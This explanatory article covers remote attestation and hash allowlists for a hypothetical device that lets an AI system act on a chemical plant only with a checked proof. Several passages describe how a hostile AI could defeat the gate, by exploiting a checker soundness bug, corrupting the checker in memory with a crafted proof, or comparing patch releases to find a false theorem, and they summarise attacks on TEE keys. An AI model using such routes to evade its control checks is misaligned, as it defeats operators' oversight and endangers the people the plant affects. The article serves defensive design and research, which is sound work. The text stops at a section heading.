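# Approving software by exact hash or by certified property in remote attestation

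## What is remote attestation, and why would a proof-checking device need it?

In remote attestation, a device gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it runs. A bank's server can use it to refuse transactions with a machine in an unknown state. A manufacturer can use it to withhold the key to an encrypted machine-learning model until the customer's device has shown what software will handle the model. In both cases the distant party cannot inspect the machine directly and may have no reason to trust its owner. A plain message such as "version 4.2 is running" would be useless because a compromised device could send it too.

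The usual form of remote attestation is binary attestation, which compares hashes of the software with a list of approved hashes. Property-based attestation instead checks whether the software has a required property, regardless of its exact version. Both need hashes, signatures and a piece of hardware that keeps a secret.

### Hashes, signatures and a root of trust

A cryptographic hash function, written H below, turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string. Changing one character of the file gives a string with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same string. A measurement is the hash of code or configuration that a device records before or while loading it.

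A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this private key signed exactly this message.

Neither tool helps much if ordinary software holds the private key, because an intruder who takes over the software can then sign anything. Manufacturers therefore keep the key in a hardware root of trust. The distant party has to trust what the manufacturer says about this component, because nothing beneath it produces evidence about it. A common example is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is designed to keep its private keys inside itself. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes how each TPM carries an endorsement key, for which the manufacturer can issue a certificate. The endorsement key lets an outsider confirm that a second key, the attestation key used for signing,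 belongs to a genuine TPM.

### One attestation, step by step

In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9334 in January 2023, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the example of a machine that starts in stages. A program in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before handing over control to it. The bootloader hashes the operating-system kernel before starting it, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each stage measures the next before running it, so no program can falsify its own measurement.

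The measurements go into a Platform Configuration Register (PCR), of which a TPM of the current generation has 24. Software cannot write a value of its choosing there. It can only extend the register:

PCR_new = H(PCR_old || m)

Here m is the new measurement and || joins two strings end to end. If the register starts at zero and then records the bootloader's measurement, m1, and the kernel's, m2, its final value is H(H(0 || m1) || m2).

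This rule keeps malicious software from hiding that it was loaded. Suppose an attacker has replaced the kernel with a malicious one. Before that kernel runs, the bootloader extends the register with its measurement. The malicious kernel can extend the register further, but to restore the expected value it would have to find an input that hashes to a given output, which H makes infeasible. Restarting the machine resets the register, but it also restarts the measurement process.

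Next the verifier, the party that will judge the evidence, sends a nonce, an unpredictable number generated for this exchange. The TPM signs the register value together with the nonce, and the signed package is called a quote. Without the nonce, an attacker could record a good quote, install malicious software and then replay the old quote. The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed values may be much older, for instance from the last time the machine started.

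The device sends the quote, usually with a log of the individual measurements, since the register holds only their combined value. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then recomputes the chain of hashes from the log. If the result matches the signed register value, nobody has edited the log. Finally, the verifier compares each measurement with its reference values, the measurements it is configured to accept, which together form its allowlist.

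Devices without a TPM can follow much the same pattern using a trusted execution environment (TEE), which runs code in an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. In Intel's version, SGX, the processor hashes a program as it loads into this area and includes the hash in a signed report. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) treats this as one instance of a general practice of measuring and comparing.

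### Who does what

RFC 9334 is an informational document that gives the parties in remote attestation fixed names but defines no protocol. The attester is the device that produces evidence, the verifier appraises that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result, for example by granting access or carrying out a command. The verifier and relying party can be separate organisations or two functions of one server. In the passport model, the attester collects a signed result from the verifier and presents it to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier.

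Two other roles give the verifier information it cannot get from the evidence. The endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the device can measure and sign properly. The reference value provider, typically the software's maker, supplies the measurements to accept. Owners, usually administrators, write the policies that the verifier and the relying party apply.

So a relying party that trusts "the hardware" is trusting several parties. A false endorsement lets a fake device pass, and a false reference value lets a genuine device pass while running bad software. The hash only identifies the software, so someone still has to say that software with that hash is acceptable. If nobody does, the default in RFC 9334 is that the relying party does not believe the attester to be compliant.

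A TPM can also make the comparison locally, through sealing. Sealing means encrypting data so that it can be decrypted only on a platform in a specified state, which in practice means one with specified register values. If a machine's owner seals a key to the state produced by the approved bootloader and kernel, a different kernel can still start but cannot unseal the key, even if no verifier is online.

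### What a proof checker does

A formal proof is a text in which every line is an axiom, a stated assumption, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines. A proof checker is a program that decides whether such a text proves its stated theorem. It does this mechanically, by testing each step against the rules.

Finding a proof can take far more work than checking it. For example, splitting 8051 into two factors takes some searching, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes finding a proof as a search through strings of symbols, where the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed. Yet a checker for Metamath, a formal system that can express ordinary mathematics, needs only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of its input.

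This asymmetry makes proofs attractive for controlling an untrusted system. Even if the party searching for a proof is hostile and cleverer than everyone else involved, it cannot get an invalid proof accepted as long as the checker works. Proof assistants such as Lean, which help people and AI systems write proofs, use the same idea. They are much larger programs, but a small part of them, the checker kernel, determines whether a proof is valid.

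A proof checker, as Imamura notes, establishes a theorem relative to a specification and assumptions, so if the specification leaves out the harm that matters, a valid proof will leave it out too. Checkers are also software, and a soundness bug can make one accept a proof of something false. This is much worse than rejecting a valid proof, which only blocks one action or delays the user. A soundness bug lets a forbidden action through, and an AI system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may well find the bug.

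### Hardware that acts only on a checked proof

Tegmark and Omohundro proposed to build this asymmetry into machines. Their "provable contracts" are secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before a physical action occurs. A DNA synthesiser would not run and a drone would not take off without a proof of safety, and a graphics processor would execute only programs that carry their own proofs. Another layer of rules would govern changes to the contracts. They write that "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker."

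Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that this is the only path to controllable advanced AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable enough adversary may find it. That seems right for a machine as formally described, but it is less clear what follows for a physical machine, which someone can heat, probe or drill into in ways the description omits. Tegmark and Omohundro list provable tamper detection among the problems still to be solved, and say that the core of the system's security rests on the hardware that checks the proofs.

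*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the idea a more general form with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier (distinct from the verifier in attestation) produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. No output reaches the world unless this verifier approves it. The guarantee can be a formal proof, but a sound upper bound on the probability of harm also qualifies.

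One objection is that nobody can write an accurate enough model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also show how to account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound can shrink quickly as n grows. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, it is about 37%.

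*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research topics. Deployment has gone less well. The main public effort was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme launched in 2024 by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through such "gatekeepers". In November 2025 ARIA dropped the programme's machine-learning track. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably acquire the needed skills anyway. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

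By May 2026 the programme had a new director, Nora Ammann, and a revised thesis. Her *Safeguarded AI* judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million originally meant for machine learning has gone to tools for formal modelling and verification, the first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in late 2027. The reasons given for the revision are the speed of AI progress and the politics of getting everyone to install a gatekeeper. They don't include any flaw in using a checked proof as the gate.

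Others have continued work on the gate itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor" that can enforce rules on what the chip does. These rules need not involve proofs. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless it installs a firmware update regularly, for example every three months. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) suggests that selected actions of AI agents should carry a compact cryptographic proof that they satisfy a formal specification.

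*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes the closest match to a proof-checking device. Two parties sign a formal contract, and an AI agent then works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, where every tool call must come with a proof that it complies with the contract. In one example, a travel agency's agent may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, but it tries to book a partner hotel that has no rating. The Airlock itself writes the statement to be proved, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. Because the hotel has no rating, the statement is false, so the Airlock accepts no proof and the booking is not made.

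All of this protects the family only if the program that checks the proofs is the one they agreed to. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore have both parties use remote attestation to verify the running build before they sign. Anyone may host the Airlock, because the parties check which program is running.

People who rely on a proof checker sometimes require one exact version. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes a task in which a prover must show that a circuit cannot reach a bad state within a fixed number of steps. The judging side accepts the proof only if drat-trim, an existing checker for such proofs, confirms it. It uses the version of drat-trim from one specified commit, an exact state of the source code. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a device that stays in service for years will need repairs and improvements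 to its checker.

### A device and three releases

Suppose a chemical plant lets an AI system propose changes to its valves and heaters. A device sits between the AI system and the plant. The AI system sends the device a proposed action with a proof. The device works out from the plant's safety rules what the proof has to establish, then runs its proof checker. If the checker accepts the proof, the device issues a signed permission, without which the plant does not carry out the action.

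The plant's controller is the relying party because it acts on these permissions. The device is the attester, and the maker of its security chip is the endorser. The plant's operator runs the verifier, which appraises the device's quotes. The developers of the proof checker are the reference value provider. The device measures the checker before loading it, so every quote covers both the checker and the software beneath it.

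The checker goes through three releases:

- C1 is the first. The operator's staff examine it and put its hash on the allowlist.
- C2 adds new features.
- C3 repairs a soundness bug that is present in both C1 and C2.

Each release has its own hash, and the three hashes bear no resemblance to one another, however small the changes between the programs.

Suppose the allowlist contains the hashes of C1 and C2, and the device reports a third value. That value might be the hash of C3, in which case the controller, following the default, rejects the only release without the bug, though it would have accepted either of the faulty ones. Or somebody might have altered the checker to accept every proof, in which case the controller is right to reject it. In both cases, the verifier sees an unfamiliar 256-bit string with a valid signature and the correct nonce. What would the relying party have to learn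 about that string, and from whom, before it could safely let the device open a valve?

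## What does a matching hash establish?

Suppose first that the device reports a value on the allowlist, the hash of C1. The controller wants to conclude that the device will permit only actions that come with a valid proof of safety. Six premises lead from the matching hash to that conclusion:

1. Genuine hardware produced the evidence and measured correctly.
2. No other file has the same hash.
3. The reference value belongs to the program that somebody evaluated.
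4. The evaluation was right.
5. The measurement covered everything that affects the program's behaviour.
6. Nothing relevant has changed since the measurement.

Cryptography strongly supports the claim that no other file has the hash, and gives some support to the claim about the hardware. The other claims depend mostly on people, build tools and the design of the device. Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) objected in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that a relying party wants assurance about behaviour, while a hash certifies only which executable is running. In their view, inferring behaviour from the hash depends on trusting the vendor's claims.

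### Genuine hardware and a unique hash

The verifier relies on the manufacturer to conclude that a signature came from genuine hardware. In SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for whole virtual machines, each processor derives its signing key from its firmware version and from secrets that AMD fused into the chip (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026, *AMD SEV-SNP*). AMD then certifies the key. The verifier therefore trusts AMD's manufacturing, firmware and handling of keys.

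Researchers have broken this arrangement in at least two ways. One attack used a chain of firmware flaws in an early generation of SEV-SNP processors to extract the secret from which the signing keys are derived. With that secret, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version. Another attack, TEE.fail, recovers signing keys by tapping the memory bus, using equipment that Imamura puts at under $1,000. Someone who holds such a key can sign a report containing C1's hash on a machine that has never run C1.

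A TPM also depends on software, because it signs a record of the hashes that software sends it. *Attestation Security*, the documentation of the open-source attestation tool Keylime, points out that nothing in the TPM makes the log entries accurate. So the verifier also relies on every stage of the startup to measure the next one correctly.

The evidence also has to come from the machine that signs the permissions. Otherwise, one machine running C1 could supply the quotes while another signs. SEV-SNP lets the software add 64 bytes to the signed report, and the usual remedy is to put the hash of a public key there. In the plant, this would be the key the controller uses to check permissions.

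Verifiers can still misread good evidence. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of a WhatsApp feature for processing private messages on SEV-SNP machines. The system took the firmware's patch level from the attestation report, where compromised firmware could falsify it, instead of from AMD's certificate. The reports also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into one machine could have replayed its report indefinitely. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed both faults before launch.

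The uniqueness of the hash is better supported. To pass off a tampered checker as C1, an outsider has to find a second file with C1's hash, which nobody knows how to do for any hash function in common use. A malicious developer has an easier task, because they can prepare both a harmless and a harmful file to have the same hash, then submit only the harmless one for approval. In 2017, researchers produced two files with the same hash under SHA-1, which early TPMs used. Nobody knows of such a pair for SHA-384, which SEV-SNP uses.

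### From the source code to the approved hash

Evaluators usually read source code, but the device hashes the binary that a compiler made from it. To check that the binary came from that source, someone can compile the source again and compare the hashes. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and build settings always give the same file, bit for bit. If the compiler writes the build time into the binary, for example, the hashes will differ even when the source is the same.

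Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 TEE deployments from source code. For 88 of them, outsiders could not make an attempt because the source code or a reference measurement was missing. Of the other 27, the researchers reproduced seven from public documentation and three more with the developers' help. The remaining 105 deployments, or 91%, were failures. Some of these were academic prototypes, but excluding prototypes raises the success rate to only 12%.

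Most of the causes they could identify were mundane. For Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, the missing information was the path of a folder on the build server. The SGX versions of the database MongoDB and the web server Nginx generated a new certificate during every build and included it in the measured code, so no two builds could match. Projects built with tools designed for reproducibility did better, and three of the seven could be reproduced. But only one of the 12 developers whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed called reproducibility a priority.

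The 105 hashes may belong to the right programs, but outsiders have to take the developers' word for it. The plant's operator could avoid this by compiling C1 from the source code that its staff examined and approving the resulting hash.

### A bug, or no public code

Now suppose the hash certainly belongs to the C1 that the staff examined, but they missed the soundness bug. The device produces the same evidence as it would if C1 were sound, and that evidence doesn't change when somebody finds the bug.

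A matching hash provides only as much assurance as the evaluation behind it. The allowlist would look the same whether someone had formally verified the checker's code or a manager had skimmed the release notes.

The verifier may not have evaluated a proprietary program itself. The vendor supplies a digest (another word for a hash), and the verifier can confirm, in Imamura's words, that "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". The verifier cannot rule out a backdoor unless someone it trusts audits the code.

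A matching hash shows that the device is running the same file as yesterday. If one digest is published for everybody, the vendor also cannot secretly send one customer a special version. This helps customers who trust the vendor's release but worry about later tampering, and does nothing for those who distrust the vendor.

### What the hashes cover

Even a correct evaluation may depend on the program running with particular libraries, settings and data. Systems differ in how much of this they measure.

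The Linux Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) began as a prototype at IBM. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) describes a modified Linux kernel that hashes every program, shared library and kernel module before running it. The kernel keeps the hashes in an ordered list and extends a TPM register with each new one. The lists were short, with about 250 entries on a typical web server and no more than 500 on one author's workstation.

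In one test they installed a rootkit (a set of tools that hides an intruder) that replaced the system's logging program with a doctored copy. The list then contained a second entry for the logging program with a different hash, so the verifier could detect a problem without any information about rootkits.

Sailer and colleagues assumed that measurements of code are enough to describe its behaviour, but they recognised that a web server's behaviour also depends on its configuration file. An untrusted administrator can leave the expected file in place and start the server with an option that makes it read another one, so hashing the expected file proves little. They proposed that the program request a measurement of the file it is about to use, and they added this to bash, the program that interprets Linux command scripts.

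TEEs usually measure at launch. SGX hashes a record of how it loads a program into an enclave, its isolated area, including the contents, position and security flags of each page of memory. SEV-SNP does something similar for a virtual machine. For every page, it updates a running digest d, in simplified form:

d_new = SHA-384(d_old || SHA-384(page) || address || type || permissions)

Changing one byte changes the final digest, and so does loading the same pages in a different order. TDX, Intel's counterpart for virtual machines, also measures the initial memory and adds four registers that can be extended while the machine runs.

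A confidential container is an application packaged with the files it needs and run inside a protected virtual machine. At launch, the host puts the hash of a policy into a field of the hardware's report. The policy lists the permitted container images by hash. A policy engine inside the virtual machine checks that the policy it receives has the reported hash, and launches only what the policy permits. The verifier checks the launch measurement to confirm that the right policy engine is running, then checks the hashes of the policy and the container image.

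| System | What the hashes cover | What they leave out unless someone adds it |
|---|---|---|
| Linux IMA (2004 prototype) | Programs, libraries and kernel modules as they load, and bash scripts | Other programs' configuration files, databases, network input |
| Intel SGX | The enclave's initial code and data | Anything the enclave reads later |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware, kernel, initial file system, kernel command line and starting processor state, in a typical launch | Disks mounted and code downloaded after the start |
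| Intel TDX | The virtual machine's initial memory and whatever software records in the four extra registers | Anything that no software records |
| Confidential containers | The virtual machine's initial state, the policy and the permitted container images | Data the application receives while running |

Designers can extend the coverage beyond launch, for example by having the kernel measure a single hash for a whole disk and then check each block against it when reading. However, Feng (2026) notes in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that cloud customers often receive guarantees about the platform and the launch but little or no view of the code that runs inside the machine.

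The WhatsApp review found two gaps of this kind. After taking the measurement, the system loaded environment variables, which are settings passed to a program when it starts. A malicious insider at Meta could have used one, LD_PRELOAD, to load their own code into the protected machine. The measurement also omitted the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the operating system. Forged tables could have given fake devices access to protected memory. In both cases, according to Trail of Bits, the attestation would still have passed. Meta now restricts the variables and has a custom bootloader check the tables.

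### An approved checker with an altered axiom file

Proof checkers are especially exposed to this problem because many read their axioms from a file. A Metamath checker, for instance, accepts whatever axioms its input file declares.

Suppose somebody adds a line to C1's axiom file stating that 0 = 1. This contradicts the other axioms. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the AI system can now prove that opening any valve is safe. C1 tests each step against the rules and correctly finds that the theorem follows from the axioms. Its hash is still on the allowlist.

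Whether the verifier detects the extra line depends on where the file is. If the file is part of an SGX enclave's initial data, SEV-SNP's initial file system or a container image, the line changes a measured hash and the verifier rejects the device. If C1 reads the file from an ordinary disk after launch, the hashes still match. In current versions of IMA, a policy determines which files the kernel hashes, so someone has to make sure it includes this one.

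The plant's safety rules also need to be hashed, because the device uses them to work out what a proof must show. So does any setting that makes the checker skip a test. In Imamura's design for auditing software, the signed report covers a public configuration that includes the axioms and goals of a formal verification. But each additional file gives the verifier another hash to keep up to date.

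The proof cannot have a reference value because it is different every time. Sailer and colleagues make the same point about customers' requests to a web server, since the verifier cannot predict which values are harmless. The checker has to handle any proof safely, including a malformed one, and only the evaluation can establish that it does.

### After the measurement

Suppose C1 also has a memory bug in the code that reads proofs. The AI system submits a file that exploits the bug and changes the running checker in memory so that it accepts every submission. C1's file on disk stays the same, and so does the hash that the device recorded when it loaded C1. If the verifier sends a new nonce, it gets a new signature on the old hash.

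Every system in the table has this gap. IMA and the extra TDX registers narrow it by recording files that load later, but they don't record an attack confined to memory, because it loads no file. Keylime warns that the IMA log cannot guarantee even a file's current state, since it records the file as it was when the system accessed it.

Rowe (2016), in *Principles of Layered Attestation*, starts from the premise that measurement can at best detect corruption, not prevent it. One response is to measure a component again shortly before relying on it, which makes the order of measurements important. In Rowe's example, a company admits computers to its network only after a virus scan. If the computer runs the scan before measuring the scanner, an attacker who corrupted the scanner long ago can make it report a clean system, then restore it just before it is measured. If the computer measures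 the scanner first, the attacker has to corrupt it in the short time before the scan, or corrupt something deeper, such as the component that measures it.

Rowe proves more generally that if a system measures deeper components before shallower ones, an attacker can avoid detection only through a recent or deep corruption. The theorem assumes that measurements accurately reflect a component's state, which is hard to achieve for a program whose memory constantly changes for legitimate reasons.

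The theorem offers the plant limited reassurance, because any corruption caused by a malicious proof would be recent. The device could start a fresh copy of C1 for every proof. This would stop a bad file from affecting later decisions, as long as the corruption did not spread beyond the checker, but the file could still get its own action approved.

A verifier can also check for changes afterwards. Sailer and colleagues point out that a machine could pass a check before a transaction and another after it, yet run malicious software in between and restart to clear the record. They propose adding the value of a TPM counter, which can only go up, to the measurement list at each start. If the second list begins with the entire first list, the machine has not restarted, and any malicious program it loaded will appear in the list, though the controller would find this out only after the valve had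 opened.

### The case for comparing hashes

Despite these gaps, binary attestation is exact in a way that other methods struggle to match. A verifier that compares hashes rejects every altered version of a measured file, including alterations that nobody has thought of, whereas a verifier that looks for bad behaviour has to recognise it. This is valuable if the attacker is an AI system that can search for a change that looks harmless to an analyst.

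Comparing hashes is also simple, which leaves little code for an attacker to exploit. Verifying the report that contains the hash is more complicated. Asad and colleagues list six steps for verifying an SEV-SNP report, including fetching certificates, checking for revoked keys and enforcing a minimum firmware version. The WhatsApp system's errors with patch levels and nonces occurred in this part of the process. But a verifier that checks properties has to do most of this work too if it relies on the same hardware.

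Finally, when the AI system requests that a valve be opened, the verifier only has to look up a hash value, and nobody has to judge what the program means. Experts can do that beforehand, spending months on C1, disagreeing about it and asking for a second opinion.

Methods that attest behaviour still depend on this lookup. Haldar and colleagues propose a trusted virtual machine that checks the programs it runs, but the verifier has to identify that virtual machine by its signed hash. They also accept that a list of approved software is manageable for closed, tightly controlled systems such as cash machines. Like a cash machine, the plant's device has one purpose and one operator, but its most important program may change much more often.

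## Why do lists of approved hashes break when software changes?

After every repair to the plant's checker, someone has to add the new hash to the allowlist before the device can work again. This is a small chore for one program from one developer, but it becomes hard when a device runs many programs that change separately, or when the devices and the list change at different times.

### How many values the list has to hold

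Suppose the plant's device measures its firmware, bootloader, operating-system kernel, one library and the checker, and the operator accepts four versions of each in any combination. Each time the device starts, it extends the five measurements into one register in a fixed order. Changing any component changes the final value, so there are 4^5 = 1,024 acceptable values.

If the device also sends its log, the verifier can look up each component separately and needs only 4 × 5 = 20 entries. A fifth version of the checker adds 4^4 = 256 values to the list of register values, but only one entry to the list of components. If the five components, with four versions each, could load in any order, as programs on a running Linux machine do, there would be 1,024 × 5! = 122,880 possible register values, but the verifier would still need only 20 component entries.

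Verifiers of long measurement lists therefore work from the log. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* describes a format that lists the accepted hashes under each file's path. But the larger count still applies wherever only the combined value is available. A TPM compares register values when it unseals a key and does not read the log. SEV-SNP reports a single launch digest covering the firmware, kernel and initial file system.

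The shorter list, with 20 entries, is also more permissive because it accepts all 1,024 combinations, even if the operator has tested only a few. If the newest checker needs a fix in the newest library, a device that pairs it with the oldest library will still pass. An operator who has tested four complete bundles can instead approve only their four register values, a list that is shorter and stricter than the 20 entries.

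Haldar and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a vendor publishes a separate patch for each bug and users apply any of them in any order. Ten independent patches to one program can produce 2^10 = 1,024 different binaries, since each patch is either present or absent. A log does not help, because all ten patches alter the same file.

The count rises much further if the order in which patches are applied also changes the bytes. Two patches, A and B, then give five binaries: the original, A alone, B alone, A followed by B, and B followed by A. Ten patches give 9,864,101 binaries, which is the sum of 10!/(10 − k)! for every k from 0 to 10, where k is the number of patches applied.

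| Number of patches | Each release includes all earlier patches | Any subset, order irrelevant | Any subset, order changes the bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 326 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 9,864,101 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

The last column applies only under fairly special conditions. The order of patches matters if, for example, each patch appends its new code to the end of the file, but not if the patches overwrite separate, fixed stretches of the file or the vendor recompiles the program from source with the chosen patches included. Dependencies between patches also rule out many subsets.

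A vendor can avoid the explosion by publishing linear releases, each containing all the earlier fixes. Haldar and colleagues accept that the remote party then only has to keep adding to its list. The plant's checker can do this because C2 follows C1 and C3 follows C2. Even so, separate builds for each type of processor and build processes that aren't reproducible both multiply the number of hashes.

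Ten million hashes of 32 bytes each take up about 320 megabytes, and a computer can search them almost instantly, but nobody can evaluate ten million programs one at a time. Someone could instead evaluate the ten patches, argue that they don't interfere with one another, and approve every combination on that basis. The assurance would then come from the argument about the patches, and the list would only record the combinations it covers.

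### Honest devices that fail the check

Even a list of manageable size can be out of date. In an example from Keylime's documentation, a tester writes a script that only prints a greeting, then runs it with administrator rights. The verifier finds 781 good entries and one file that isn't on the list, so it marks the machine as failed and stops polling it.

A server that runs a program missing from the list can lose its connections to other servers within seconds. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) used Keylime to protect rented physical servers and simulated an attack by running an unlisted script. Keylime detected the mismatch in under a second and revoked the server's network key. After about three seconds in total, the other servers had cut off their encrypted connections to it. Running a program that an honest administrator had just updated would trigger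 the same response if its new hash was not on the list.

Security patches commonly break lists of approved hashes, because machines often install them automatically. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) identifies this as a major obstacle to using integrity enforcement in production. Updates to startup software cause the same problem. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* explains how to generate a policy from a machine's current boot log, but warns that the policy is "very strict" and that kernel and system updates will change the boot process.

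Ruffin, Wang and colleagues studied this problem experimentally in *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice* (2025), a case study of Keylime. According to Sasaki and colleagues, they showed that unexpected operating-system updates can make attestation fail and raise false alarms, and that the system could miss attacks. Generating policies dynamically reduced these problems, but verification still depended on continuous online monitoring.

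An update causes no false alarm if its hashes are already on the list when the machine runs the new files. The case study is therefore stronger evidence for coordinating updates with the list than for the claim that exact comparison cannot work at all.

False alarms also make real ones harder to notice. Suppose the plant's device updates 20 times a year, each update raises an alarm, and somebody tampers with the device's software once in ten years. Over the decade, 200 of the 201 alarms will be false. An engineer who has approved a new hash 200 times may well approve the hash of the tampered software too, particularly if the plant stands idle until someone approves it.

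An engineer can't tell from a hash mismatch alarm alone whether it was caused by an authorised change or an integrity violation. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026), which tests runtime attestation for applications that control mobile networks, concludes that such systems need a way to distinguish the two, and suggests combining hashes with observations of the running application.

### Updating the list automatically

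One remedy is to generate the list from the same source as the updates. Keylime includes a tool that can build a policy from a local or remote repository of RPM packages, the format in which Red Hat and Fedora distribute Linux software. If the operator does this before the machines install the packages, the policy will already contain the new hashes.

A policy generated from the distribution's repository can still be out of date by the time a machine updates. Suppose the operator generates the policy at noon, the distribution publishes a new kernel at one o'clock, and a machine installs it at two. The machine fails attestation, even though it hasn't been compromised, because the policy doesn't include the new kernel's hash. The operator can prevent this by keeping a private copy of the repository, generating the policy from that copy, and letting machines install packages only from there.

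When hashes are imported automatically, a program's place on the list also shows only that it was in the repository, not that the operator's staff examined it and found it acceptable. Anyone who can insert a package into that repository can get its hash approved. Keylime's documentation recommends creating policies on an encrypted computer that is permanently isolated from the internet, and signing the policy's hash before moving it to another machine. That advice suits a list that changes twice a year much better than one that follows a public repository every day.

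Another remedy is to sign each file, so that the verifier can recognise an authorised update without knowing its hash beforehand. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* proposes a separate repository that adds signatures to a distribution's packages. The repository copies the packages from volunteer-run servers, and the design assumes that an adversary may control some of them. The method made 99.76% of the packages in the main and community repositories of Alpine, a small Linux distribution, safe to install on integrity-enforced systems.

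A distribution can also provide the signatures itself. *Fedora 42 and Systemd/UKI* describes an optional plugin that adds Fedora's signature to every file. IMA includes the signature with each measurement, and the verifier checks it using Fedora's public certificate. Ordinary updates include new signatures, so the operator doesn't have to maintain a list of hashes for these files.

For the plant, this would move the decision to whoever holds the signing key. If the checker's developers sign C3, the verifier can accept it within minutes of release, before anyone at the plant has looked at it. That is useful for an urgent repair, but an attacker who stole the key could sign a checker that approves every proof, and the verifier would accept it.

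### Outdated versions that still pass

Signatures also make it harder to prevent downgrades to versions with known bugs. C1 and C2 carry genuine signatures from the same developers as C3, and those signatures remain valid after a soundness bug is discovered. An attacker who can write to the device's disk could replace C3 with C1 and its original signature. Keylime's documentation acknowledges that file signatures, unlike hashes, do not protect against such downgrades.

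An exact list lets the operator delete C1 and C2, but somebody has to remember to do it. A missing version is easy to notice because a device stops working, while an old version left on the list has no visible effect until somebody exploits it. Operators therefore have the most reason to fix mistakes that block honest devices, and a neglected list is likely to fill up with old programs.

Deciding when to delete a hash is also hard. If the operator deletes C1 and C2 as soon as C3 appears, every device that hasn't updated will fail attestation. If the operator waits, devices with a known soundness bug will keep passing. The repair may also reveal the bug, since anyone with both versions can compare them. That comparison could help an AI system find a false theorem that C2 accepts.

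Haldar and colleagues raise a related difficulty with revocation. If verifiers fetch a list of revoked certificates at intervals, access can continue for some time after a revocation. Checking at every attestation would close the gap, but they considered this very inefficient. For the plant, checking before opening a valve seems easy to justify because the lookup is quick, although the controller then needs a rule for what to do when the lookup fails.

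Deleting the old hash can make even an updated device fail attestation. IMA only adds entries to its log, so a device that runs C2 on Monday and C3 on Tuesday without restarting will report both. If the operator deleted C2's hash on Monday night, a verifier that reads the whole log on Tuesday will find an unapproved entry. Restarting the device clears the log, so an update procedure has to include a restart even when the new checker could run without one.

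Work already in progress complicates the change further. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) is about running a customer's private adaptation of an AI model on a provider's protected machine. It suggests that the parties should coordinate the end of the old version's authorisation with outstanding requests when the service changes. The plant has a similar problem with permissions. Suppose that at 9:58 the device, running C2, signs a permission to open a valve. The operator withdraws C2 at 10:00, and the controller is about to act on the permission at 10:02. The signature is genuine, but C2 may have accepted a false proof. The safe choice is to discard the permission and make the AI system submit its proof again to C3.

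### Patches that wait for approval

A list that is slow to add new hashes also gives the device's owner a reason not to install fixes. Haldar and colleagues predict that users may put off patches and upgrades just to keep passing attestation. They infer this from the incentive, which is clear enough, and did not measure how often it happens.

Suppose the verifier takes 14 days to approve C3. A device that installs C3 on the first day will fail attestation for those 14 days, while a device that keeps C2 will pass, even though it is running a checker with a known soundness bug.

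Shortening the delay helps with both outcomes. But part of the delay may be the time experts need to evaluate C3, and cutting that time weakens the assurance the hash is supposed to provide. The operator can safely save time on the mechanical steps, such as compiling the program, computing its hash and sending the new list to the verifier.

### Keys that an update locks away

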